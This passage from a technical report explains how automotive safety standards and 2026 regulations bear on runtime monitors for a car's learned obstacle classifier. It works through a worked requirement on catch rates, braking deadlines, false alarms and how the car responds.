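ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by an inadequate design rather than a fault. In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design, and a triggering condition is a circumstance in which that weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. For example, a classifier has a functional insufficiency if its training data contain few pictures taken against low sun. Driving west on a clear evening is then a triggering condition, because the classifier may label a stopped lorry "road".

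The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Low sun is a known hazardous scenario for most camera systems. Developers can add training images, a sensor or a monitor, or forbid driving in low sun. An unknown hazardous scenario is one the developers haven't thought of, perhaps a lorry with a photograph of an empty road on its rear doors. Developers have to search for such scenarios by analysis and driving, and they stop when they can argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion.

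ISO 21448 leaves the company to choose and justify its criterion for acceptable risk. The principles that Abbaspour and colleagues list include a positive risk balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes, and reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable. A monitor could satisfy the first principle but not the second. If the car with its monitor is already safer than human drivers, it has a positive risk balance. But if adding a cheap second sensor would halve the remaining misses, that would still be reasonably practicable, so the company would have to add it to meet the second principle.

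The two standards can also lead to different conclusions about the same component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and considered the hazard that the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated it QM because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis rated it S2 and C2, meaning a risk of severe injury that drivers can normally prevent. Under the ISO 26262 table, those grades are compatible with QM only if the situation is rare. ISO 21448 has no such cut-off and calls for an evaluation of any hazard that can injure someone and that people cannot always control. The team assumed that the risk in its example exceeded the acceptance criterion, so the example illustrates the procedure without measuring the actual risk. It still shows that a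 QM rating is a poor reason to leave out a monitor for a perception component.

ISO 21448 calls for the company to keep watching for new hazardous scenarios after the car goes on sale. A cluster of monitor alarms at one junction, for example, may reveal a triggering condition that nobody had listed. But if the classifier and the monitor both fail in a scenario, there is no alarm. To find such scenarios, the company also has to examine some of the frames that raised no alarm, along with crashes, complaints and moments when a passenger or a remote operator stopped the car.

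### Standards for AI and for the whole automated car

ISO 21448 applies to any design, with or without machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to components that contain AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but has to convert or withdraw after a few years. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, set separate requirements for the training and test data, and consider measures in the design around the network, such as a monitor. It also covers operation, including checks for drift between the data the car meets and the training data. For the example car, one requirement might state which kinds of fog the training data must contain and how dense the fog may get before the monitor has to raise an alarm.

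ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report whose list of necessary abilities already included determining when the car's performance has dropped below what the design assumes and reacting to the drop. An alarm that no other component acts on would not meet the need to react.

UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It lists many points the argument should address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Its most useful idea for a monitor is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. Suppose the case claims that the monitor catches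 95 of every 100 misses in rain. If labelled recordings from the fleet show that it catches only 80, the company can learn that the claim is false before a crash happens.

| Standard | What it asks of the monitor | Evidence that would answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Detect faults in time, and be free of faults itself to the required ASIL | Hazard analysis; deliberately injected faults; code reviews and tests; analysis of causes that could disable monitor and classifier together |
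| ISO 21448:2022 | Reduce the risk from known triggering conditions and help to reveal unknown ones | Missed and false alarms measured in fog, glare and other listed conditions; field data, including frames without an alarm |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Meet requirements derived for the AI component; if learned, have suitable data of its own | A trace from each requirement to data and tests; results on data kept apart from training; a plan for drift and retraining |
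| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Work as part of a car that notices degraded performance and responds safely | Tests of the whole chain from alarm to slower driving or a stop |
| UL 4600, third edition | Support a stated claim in the safety case, and show when the claim stops being true | Safety performance indicators with limits set in advance; records of what the company did when one was exceeded |

### Can the monitor be a safety mechanism?

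One design labels the learned classifier QM and makes a monitor responsible for ASIL D. On paper, ISO 26262 allows this split, and it is attractive because the company would no longer have to explain how a neural network can meet an ASIL.

The plan works for real faults. A monitor can recompute a checksum over the network's weights, detect that the camera has delivered the same image twenty times, or raise an alarm when the classifier takes too long. These are ordinary ISO 26262 safety mechanisms, and engineers know how to develop them to any ASIL.

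If a safety requirement is split between the classifier and the monitor, each must satisfy the whole requirement alone. To cover obstacles the classifier misses without a fault, the monitor would have to recognise every dangerous miss and get the car stopped in time, which would make it an obstacle detector in its own right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can't do that, since some missed pedestrians look ordinary. The independence of the classifier and the monitor is also doubtful if they share a camera, because low sun affects both.

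Suppose the monitor instead raises an alarm if the lidar measures at least 20 points more than 20 cm above the road, in the car's path and within 30 m, while the classifier labels that region "road". Engineers can review every line of a program that applies this rule, test every branch and calculate its longest running time, so they can develop it to ASIL D. The ASIL then gives confidence that the program applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule is good enough. If the fallen timber is 15 cm high, the monitor will never raise an alarm, even though it is working as specified. ISO 21448 covers how many real obstacles the rule catches, at what distance and in how much rain, which engineers can only find out by measuring.

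If the monitor is itself a neural network, a distribution shift may mislead it just when the classifier goes wrong. Developers can give an ASIL to the software that runs the network, but that rating doesn't measure whether the trained weights produce correct judgements. Such a monitor may still be useful. If the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 100 in fog and the monitor catches 90 in 100 of those misses, only 1 obstacle in 1,000 gets past both. Developers have to support this performance claim with the same kinds of data and tests they use for the classifier. The published safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians, uses this kind of argument for its learned monitor.

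Safety is easier to demonstrate for driver assistance, as Werling and colleagues illustrate with lane keeping. Even a driver holding the wheel can't control a sudden, violent turn, so preventing one calls for ASIL D. A limit on steering force prevents this without using perception. The driver can handle the gentler errors that remain, so for those the company might accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests.

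Only part of this applies to the obstacle classifier. A limit on braking could soften the car's reaction to a false obstacle, but it would also weaken braking for some real ones. No limit can make the car brake for an obstacle it has missed, though a lower top speed would make the collision less severe. A self-driving car also has no driver to handle the errors that the limit doesn't prevent.

### Who works out the permitted error rate?

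Werling and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the standards. ISO 21448 suggests that companies developing self-driving cars break a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into performance figures for its components, but it is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that they have already done so. Whoever builds the monitor needs such a figure to test whether it catches enough misses.

Suppose a company accepts one fatal collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and its car encounters a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours. If every failure to stop were fatal, the car could fail to stop in at most 1 of every 100,000 encounters. A classifier that persistently misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would then need a monitor that catches 99 of every 100 such misses in time. The company chooses the collision rate it accepts, but the other figures depend on the city, the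 speed, the weather and the classifier, so no standard could supply them for every car.

Testing only the finished car, without the breakdown, isn't practical. To show with 95% confidence that fatal collisions happen no more than once in 10 million hours, the company would need to drive about 30 million hours without one. That would take a thousand cars, each driving eight hours a day, over ten years, and each significant software change would cast doubt on whether the hours already driven still count. Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap".

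One proposal is to design the car with redundant parts, measure each part's errors, and calculate the risk of the whole by simulation. In the simplest example, three different sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated miss probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the errors are independent, two or more sensors will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

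Most of the saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, and a distribution shift could make that assumption false. Suppose heavy spray blinds two of the sensors together in 1 encounter in 10,000. The probability of failure rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, but a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no case where spray blinds both sensors. The BMW team assumes independence only for a first calculation, and its full method has a separate step for errors that occur together.

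The method supported the approval of a real product, which is good evidence that a company can carry out the breakdown. However, the product drove only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and city streets have many more kinds of obstacle and many more ways for two sensors to fail together. The developers also wrote the account themselves and chose its example figures more for clarity than realism.

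### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have also mostly left the error rates to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate common vehicle rules, adopted what Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global framework for automated driving systems. The draft approved in January relied on a safety case rather than a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft's benchmark was a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

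The framework has two texts because the countries involved belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. A car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, but the United States, Canada and China are not members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same content but takes effect only when a country writes it into national law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

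In late 2026 neither text binds a manufacturer by itself. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. CTV News counts 62 members, so blocking it would take 13 objections. The members who voted in June were unanimous.

Once they apply, the rules will require an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. Manufacturers will also have to monitor performance continuously after the cars go on sale and report on it, according to UN News (2026). Reportable occurrences include a failure to meet the regulation's requirements for the driving system, and one proposal would delete "collision" as an example under that heading, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Read literally,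 the heading could cover an obstacle that the car missed without hitting it. But the manufacturer can report such a miss only if the car's systems or later analysis detected it, so a company with a poor monitor might report fewer misses.

Negotiators are still working on the details of the rules. In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A software update that made every car miss the same kind of barrier would be one such failure. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the proposal among the candidate amendments.

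### EU type approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU requirements for fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated valet parking. Until now the approval scheme for these vehicles has allowed only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for valet parking, as a step towards lifting that limit for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

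The 2022 regulation makes nearly the same distinction as the two ISO standards. "Functional safety" concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety" concerns hazards without a fault, for which the regulation gives "false/missed detection" as an example. Manufacturers have to demonstrate both. They also can't excuse a missed detection by blaming difficult light, because the car must cope with every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario in its ODD, and the definition of a critical scenario mentions low sun glaring into the cameras.

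No clause requires a monitor for the classifier by name, but several create work for one:

- The car must detect obstacles such as debris and lost cargo.
- It must recognise the conditions that bound its ODD, including rain, snow, fog and light, and stop safely when it reaches them.
- It must diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task.

The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software, so the duty to diagnose faults doesn't clearly cover an obstacle missed by a network that is working as built. The duty to evaluate the car's own ability is broader and could well cover such a miss, although it appears under the heading of failures. The duty to recognise fog and poor light is the clearest of the three. A manufacturer whose ODD excludes dense fog needs a way for the car to detect it.

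Approval tests check for both kinds of classifier error. The car must avoid objects it cannot drive over, such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle, and must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The example car would fail if it braked at its full 6 m/s² for a harmless object. In a precautionary stop, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 m at 4 m/s², compared with 16 m at 6 m/s², so an alarm that leads to a gentle stop has to come earlier than one that leads to emergency braking.

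The regulation also requires the car to record certain events, including emergency manoeuvres, precautionary stops and collisions, with a reason where appropriate. The car will therefore record a stop triggered by an alarm, but a missed alarm will lead to a record only if the car crashes or makes an emergency manoeuvre. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within one second, in which the example car travels 14 m and classifies ten frames, so an investigator will need more precise records than the regulation requires to tell whether an alarm came in time.

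### American crash reports and the letter of July 2026

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and none of those standards requires a monitor for an obstacle classifier. NHTSA relies instead on its powers to investigate defects, order recalls and demand information.

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The 2025 version of the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including fatal ones. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gave notice that the agency would seek approval to reinstate this reporting programme with modifications, so companies need to check which version applies.

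The order requires a report only when there is a crash, so it provides little information about monitors. A car that misses a mattress but happens to pass beside it generates no report, and neither do false alarms that end in gentle stops. NHTSA can get counts of these events only by asking for them, as it did when it demanded Tesla's figures for correct, false and missed alarms in its poor-visibility investigation.

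On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator called the inability to detect and respond properly to such situations a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", a contrast the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also points out.

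The letter doesn't cite ISO 21448, but it uses that standard's term. A developer can therefore no longer plausibly treat a fire engine parked across a lane as an unknown scenario. It belongs on the list of known hazardous scenarios, with its own tests of the classifier and the monitor. The term also covers failures outside detection. If a car recognises a flare and drives on, the insufficiency is in its planner, and a better obstacle monitor would not help.

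The letter is a "call to action" and creates no new legal duty. Developers still have reason to heed it, because the agency that sent it can open investigations and promises enforcement against those who leave significant safety problems unsolved. Zoox's recall over smoke followed within weeks. More detailed American guidance may follow. In October, NHTSA submitted a non-binding outline to the UN working group with possible chapters on emergency responders, safety cases and continuous safety monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

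## Deciding what the monitor must catch, how soon, and what the car then does

Under the standards, manufacturers decide which errors a monitor must catch and how quickly. Engineers can work this out backwards from the harm. Here, the hazard is that the car hits an obstacle the classifier labelled as road. The requirement should state the errors, the distances, the deadline and the permitted number of false alarms, so a tester can check each one.

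### From the hazard to the errors that cause it

Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can check this directly by testing whether the nearest thing the robot's laser senses is farther away than the robot's braking distance. The same check would make a car stop for everything the laser sensed, including traffic that only calls for slowing down a little. Engineers also can't write a similar check for raw camera pixels, because no simple rule connects pixels to a collision. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend writing the requirement in terms of the learned model's input, activations or output.

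The monitor need not raise an alarm for every wrong label, because work cited by Ferreira and colleagues shows that a detector's errors endanger a car only at certain speeds and distances. The misses that matter are those of obstacles in the car's path, at distances where the car should already be preparing to brake. For people, the monitored zone must extend beyond the path to include anyone who could walk into the path before the car arrives.

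A requirement for the obstacle classifier should refer to misses that last long enough to prevent a stop, because how long a miss lasts matters more than how often misses occur. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested a car following another vehicle and found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, ties each hazard to a sequence of wrong frames. In its example, the car repeatedly mislocates an oncoming vehicle, so it misjudges that vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it.

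The requirement also has to state how large an error may be before the monitor must catch it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) took errors of about 1 m in position and 3 m/s in speed as typical of those that endanger safety. Its monitor reliably caught position errors above 0.7 m, but caught lasting speed errors only above 6 m/s. Without the 3 m/s target, readers could not tell that the speed result was inadequate. For missed obstacles, the requirement should set a minimum size. The example car can drive over a thin branch, so the minimum might be a height of 10 cm, which would include the 15 cm timber that the lidar rule in the previous section would have ignored.

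The requirement developed here covers only obstacles that the classifier misses. False obstacles need a different remedy, because an alarm that makes the car brake can't prevent needless braking. To cancel the braking, the monitor would have to determine reliably that the road is clear, and an error could kill someone.

### The time budget

At 50 km/h the example car needs 16.1 m to brake to a stop. Suppose 0.5 s passes between the alarm and full braking, while the planner reacts and pressure builds in the brakes. The car travels 6.9 m in that time, so it needs 23 m altogether. If an obstacle first becomes visible at 40 m, 17 m remain for the classifier and the monitor together, which is about 1.2 s or 12 frames. Within that time, either the tracker must report the obstacle or the monitor must raise an alarm.

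| Speed | Braking distance | Travelled in 0.5 s | Time left if visible at 40 m | Time left if visible at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 4.2 m | 3.6 s (36 frames) | 10.8 s (108 frames) |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 6.9 m | 1.2 s (12 frames) | 5.5 s (55 frames) |
| 100 km/h | 64.3 m | 13.9 m | None | 0.8 s (7 frames) |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h quadruples the braking distance and doubles the distance travelled during the delay and between frames. At 100 km/h the car needs 78 m to stop. If the obstacle becomes visible at 40 m, the car hits it at about 77 km/h even if the alarm is immediate. To keep the same 12 frames for detection, the classifier and the monitor would have to work at about 112 m, where a fallen box may cover only a few pixels. A monitor that meets its requirement in town may therefore raise the alarm too late on a motorway.

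*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the same problem with a camera running at 10 frames a second. The car keeps moving after a miss begins, and if the monitor takes too long to detect it, even full braking can't prevent the crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no control can prevent a failure. For the example car at 50 km/h, the set includes any position less than 16.1 m from an obstacle that the car can't steer around.

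ISO 26262 sets a similar deadline with its fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to the hazardous event. Engineers can use the same calculation for a miss without a fault, but the interval has to end when the collision becomes unavoidable, 1.7 s after the obstacle becomes visible at 40 m. Subtracting the 0.5 s delay leaves the monitor 1.2 s. If a team instead ended the interval when the car reaches the obstacle, at 2.9 s, the monitor would get 2.4 s and the brakes would engage only at impact.

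*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small delays matter. It simulated a half-metre-long model car in crossing traffic and counted an alarm as useful only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment at which braking could prevent the collision. Of 309 collisions that braking could have prevented, two sets of alarms together gave useful warning of 231. The other 78 also produced alarms, but the better alarm typically came 0.05 s after that last moment. Delaying all measurements by 0.05 s increased the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 578, and a delay of 0.1 s increased it to 969. These monitors used the obstacles' positions and the planner's calculations, so the experiment did not test whether a monitor can find an obstacle that a classifier has missed.

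A car that misses the deadline may still avoid a severe crash. If the example car brakes 0.05 s too late at 50 km/h, it hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. Testers should therefore record how late each alarm came as well as whether it met the deadline.

### How many misses and how many false alarms

The previous section started from an accepted collision rate and calculated that the monitor must catch 99 of every 100 persistent misses in time. The example assumed that a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 100 hours and that the classifier persistently misses 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians.

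*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also works backwards from a permitted failure rate for the vehicle, and accounts for how often the car is in a potentially dangerous situation at each speed. If the car is in such situations 2% of the time, a limit of one failure in 10 million hours allows one severe perception error in 200,000 hours. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds. According to the study, this may not hold, because misses farther away begin to matter as the car drives faster.

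How many false alarms the monitor can be allowed depends on what the car does in response. On the figures above, the classifier persistently misses a pedestrian about once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor caused one needless emergency stop an hour, the car would make 100,000 needless stops for each pedestrian saved. If only 1 in 1,000 of those stops led to a rear-end collision, that would be 100 collisions per pedestrian saved. Limiting needless stops to one in 1,000 hours would reduce this to one collision for every ten pedestrians saved.

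The rate of 1 in 1,000 is a guess. The phantom-braking complaints described earlier can't be used to get a better figure, because the drivers typically cut the braking short. A limit of one emergency stop in 1,000 hours is very strict for a camera that delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a single suspicious frame can't be enough to trigger a stop. The limit can be much looser if the car only slows down, since a brief drop to 35 km/h rarely hurts anyone.

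### What the car can do after an alarm

The table is for the example car driving at 50 km/h and includes the 0.5 s delay wherever the car changes speed. The times for people are assumptions.

| Response | Time needed | Shifts it suits | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down to 35 km/h | 2.6 s at 2 m/s² | Fog, rain, glare | Too slow for an obstacle already close; impatient drivers may overtake |
| Widen the gap to the car ahead by 14 m | About 10 s, driving 5 km/h slower | Spray; late or flickering detection of traffic ahead | Other cars cut in; no help with a stationary object |
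| Rely on another sensor | 0.1 to 0.3 s if it is already running | Low sun, darkness, a failed camera, an unfamiliar solid object | The same weather may affect both sensors |
| Ask a remote operator | 10 s or more | An unfamiliar scene in front of a stopped car | Lost connection; the operator sees the same poor image |
| Hand over to a driver | 2 s if attentive, much longer if not | Conditions that the car can predict well ahead | The car travels 28 m in two seconds |
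| Pull over | 7.4 s and 55 m at 2 m/s², plus time to find a space | Lasting fog, a failed camera | The car may hit something at the roadside |
| Stop in lane | 2.8 s and 23 m at 6 m/s², or 4 s and 31 m at 4 m/s² | An unseen object ahead, sudden loss of view | Rear-end collision; a blocked fire engine |

Even a gentle stop carries some risk of being hit from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports fourteen actual and two simulated rear-end collisions involving Waymo's cars, and in all but one the other vehicle ran into the Waymo car. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or signals. Six of those eight involved a speed difference below 6 mph (10 km/h). A hard stop on an apparently empty road is probably more dangerous, because the driver behind sees no red light or queue ahead and so doesn't expect it.

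A car that stops may also have to stay where it is. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a car tries to reach when it can't safely continue, such as standing on the hard shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without examining its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that even a proper one may leave an unacceptable risk. Even if nobody is hurt when a false alarm stops a car in a narrow street, the car can hold up a fire engine until someone moves it.

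The best place to stop depends on the road. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), which examines how cars leave a minimal risk condition, the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, especially on a highway, while staying in the lane is less dangerous on urban and rural roads. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane, the remote operator should check whether it can still reach the shoulder. Leaving the lane also helps the traffic behind: in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), following vehicles took longer to close up again when the faulty vehicle braked in its lane than when it left the lane.

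Stopping on the shoulder can also be dangerous. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) analysed the "safe halt" of an unmanned vehicle that shields roadworks as a possible source of harm. Another vehicle may already be standing on the shoulder, and a halt where cars join or leave the motorway can end in a rear-end collision. To pull over, a car with an unreliable classifier also has to steer into a space that the classifier may have wrongly labelled as free. Unless the car can check the space another way, it has to stay in its lane.

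### Why fog allows more time than an unseen object

Fog makes the classifier more likely to miss an obstacle, but there may be none on the road at that moment. Suppose visibility drops from 40 m to 25 m. At 50 km/h the car needs 23 m to stop, so the classifier and the monitor have time for only one frame, down from 12. Slowing to 35 km/h gives them 12 frames again. If the monitor takes one second to notice the fog and the car takes 2.6 s to slow down, the car is at higher risk for 3.6 s. If a pedestrian is in its path every 100 hours on average, the chance of encountering one in those 3.6 s is about 1 in 100,000.

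If the classifier has missed an object 30 m ahead, the car will hit it in 2.2 s unless it brakes, and the monitor has only the first 0.5 s, or five frames, to detect the error. A remote operator who needs ten seconds can't help. A gentle stop at 4 m/s² takes 31 m, so even after a prompt alarm, the car would still hit the object at about 10 km/h. It has to brake hard, or use another sensor that is already running and has seen the object.

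The car can't choose between these responses if the alarm reports only that an image is unusual. Treating fog as an unseen object causes an emergency stop in poor visibility, where the driver behind can hardly see the car. With the opposite mistake, the car hits the object at reduced speed. The alarm therefore has to include the affected region, its distance and, if possible, the cause. The designers have to decide in advance which mistake they prefer when the monitor can't determine whether something is in the car's path within stopping range.

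### Systems that degrade in steps

Designers can prepare several responses and have the car use the mildest adequate one. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, show one way to link a monitor to these responses. They add haze and blur of varying strength to images of road signs, measure a sign classifier's accuracy on each combination, and train a monitor to recognise the resulting safety level. In their example, the car operates normally when accuracy is above 90% and makes an emergency stop when it is below 20%.

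The same limits would not suit an obstacle classifier. A classifier that is right in 95% of frames can still miss a fallen box in every frame until the car hits it, and the scheme would allow normal driving. An accuracy of 15% could be equally misleading if all the errors are false obstacles at the roadside. Designers would have to base the levels on how late the classifier detects obstacles in the car's path.

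Researchers have more recently sought gentler responses than switching from normal driving to a stop. Zheng and colleagues criticise two-state designs as too cautious at highway speeds. They describe a 2026 method by Yun and Azizan that avoids abrupt manoeuvres by widening the safety margin as the uncertainty of the car's measurements grows. However, if an unfamiliar object doesn't raise the uncertainty estimate, the margin stays too small. Zheng and colleagues also observe that methods for physical hazards come with mathematical guarantees more often than methods for unfamiliar scenes, which rely heavily on tests.

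Some responses work with hardly any perception. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors after the car has lost all external positioning. Other designs place imaginary obstacles where the sensors can't see, so the planner treats that space as occupied. In fog, an imaginary obstacle at the limit of visibility would force the example car to drive slowly enough to stop in time.

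The choice of responses also determines what equipment the car needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes continuing to drive at reduced capability after a fault from only carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. To keep driving in fog on lidar, a car needs a lidar good enough for ordinary driving, but it may need much less if it only has to stop. The paper's calculations use an invented vehicle, so they can't show how well any real car would perform.

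*Connected Dependability Cage* describes a longer series of responses, in which the car excludes a disagreeing detector, switches to one that doesn't use learning, and finally stops or calls a remote operator. Its published trial in a car park triggered emergency stops but did not validate the switch to the non-learning detector. This gap is common because stopping a test car is much easier than showing that it can safely keep driving after an alarm.

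### When normal driving may resume

Without a rule for ending the response, the car may keep switching back and forth. If it slows down whenever visibility is below 40 m and speeds up whenever it is above 40 m, it might do both every few seconds in patchy fog, which would annoy passengers and confuse the driver behind. Zheng and colleagues describe this "chattering" as a problem with faults that develop gradually or are hard to identify. The usual remedy is to set a higher limit for resuming than for slowing down and to require the improvement to last. For example, the car could slow down below 40 m and resume its normal speed only after visibility has stayed above 50 m for ten seconds.

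After an emergency stop, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the road is clear. If the car stops 2 m from the fallen timber, the bonnet may hide the timber from the camera. The image then shows an ordinary road, the alarm ends, and a car that resumes automatically drives into the timber. Before resuming, the car therefore needs positive evidence that the path is clear, from a sensor that can see the area or from a remote operator. Repeated stops should also count against resuming, because a third alarm in ten minutes suggests a lasting problem even if each one ended by itself.

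### A complete requirement for the example car

The following requirement applies when the example car drives without a human driver on town roads at up to 50 km/h. It covers only obstacles in the car's path. People approaching from the side would need a separate requirement. The catch rate and the limit on emergency stops follow from the risks assumed above, so a company that assumes different risks would have to recalculate them.

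1. **Errors to catch.** The monitor must detect when the classifier labels as road any object at least 10 cm high that stands in the car's planned path within 40 m.
2. **Deadline.** The monitor must raise a braking alarm before the car is 23 m from the object. For an object visible from 40 m, this allows 1.2 s or 12 frames. If an object first appears too close for that, the alarm must come within 0.3 s to reduce the impact speed.
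3. **Catch rate.** For objects visible from 40 m, the monitor must meet the deadline for at least 99 of every 100 misses that would otherwise leave the car unable to stop. It must achieve this separately in clear daylight, at night, in rain, in fog, in low sun and with unfamiliar objects.
4. **Response to a missed object.** The car must be braking at 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of the alarm.
5. **Poor visibility.** The monitor must raise a visibility alarm within 1 s when it can no longer judge the road out to 40 m. The car must then slow down at 2 m/s² to a speed that again leaves 1.2 s for detection, such as 35 km/h when it can see 25 m. If it can see less than 12 m, which would require a speed below 20 km/h, it must pull over, or stop in its lane if it can't confirm that the roadside is free.
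6. **False alarms.** The monitor may cause at most one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours and one needless slowdown an hour.
7. **Loss of the monitor.** If the monitor delivers no result for 0.3 s, the car must respond as if it could see less than 12 m.
8. **Resuming.** After a visibility alarm, the car may return to normal speed once it has been able to judge the road out to 50 m for ten seconds. After an emergency stop, it may move only when another sensor or a remote operator has confirmed that its path is free. After a third emergency stop within ten minutes, it must pull over as soon as it can do so safely and wait for a remote operator to release it.
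9. **Clearing the road.** Whenever the car stops in a traffic lane because of an alarm, it must contact a remote operator within ten seconds, so that someone can move it before it blocks an emergency vehicle.

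## Monitors that judge one frame at a time

A single-frame monitor computes a score from the current camera image and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In the example car, it can do this ten times a second, so if an object becomes visible at 40 m, the monitor can score 12 frames before the braking deadline. But successive frames are very similar, so if the monitor raises no alarm on the first frame, it will often raise none on the next 11.

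A monitor can score the image, the classifier's internal activations or the classifier's output. Engineers can also train a separate network to predict the classifier's errors.

### Checks on image quality

The simplest monitors look for blur, glare and blockage without machine learning. A common blur check measures how abruptly brightness changes. For each pixel, it adds the brightness of the two neighbours in the same row and subtracts twice the pixel's own brightness (the full version also uses the pixels above and below). At a sharp edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, the results are 150 on one side and −150 on the other. If a smeared lens spreads the same edge over the values 50, 100, 150 and 200, the largest results are only 50 and −50. The variance of the results over a region containing the edge is therefore nine times smaller when the edge is blurred. The monitor calculates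 this variance and raises an alarm if it is too low.

Glare saturates the camera, so a monitor can count the pixels at or near maximum brightness. It should count them in the part of the image that shows the road, since a white sky does little harm. Blockage is harder to detect from one frame, because a patch of mud on the lens can look like the side of a dark van. A few seconds of video from the moving car can distinguish them, because only the van moves across the image.

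These checks catch covariate shift, but only the kinds the engineers thought of. They also mistake some good images for bad ones. Smooth asphalt at night may count as blurred because it has few edges, and fresh snow may count as glare. None of the checks raises an alarm for timber on the road on a clear day.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the classifier's training images, without labels. The score is the average squared difference between the n original pixels xᵢ and the rebuilt pixels x̂ᵢ:

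error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

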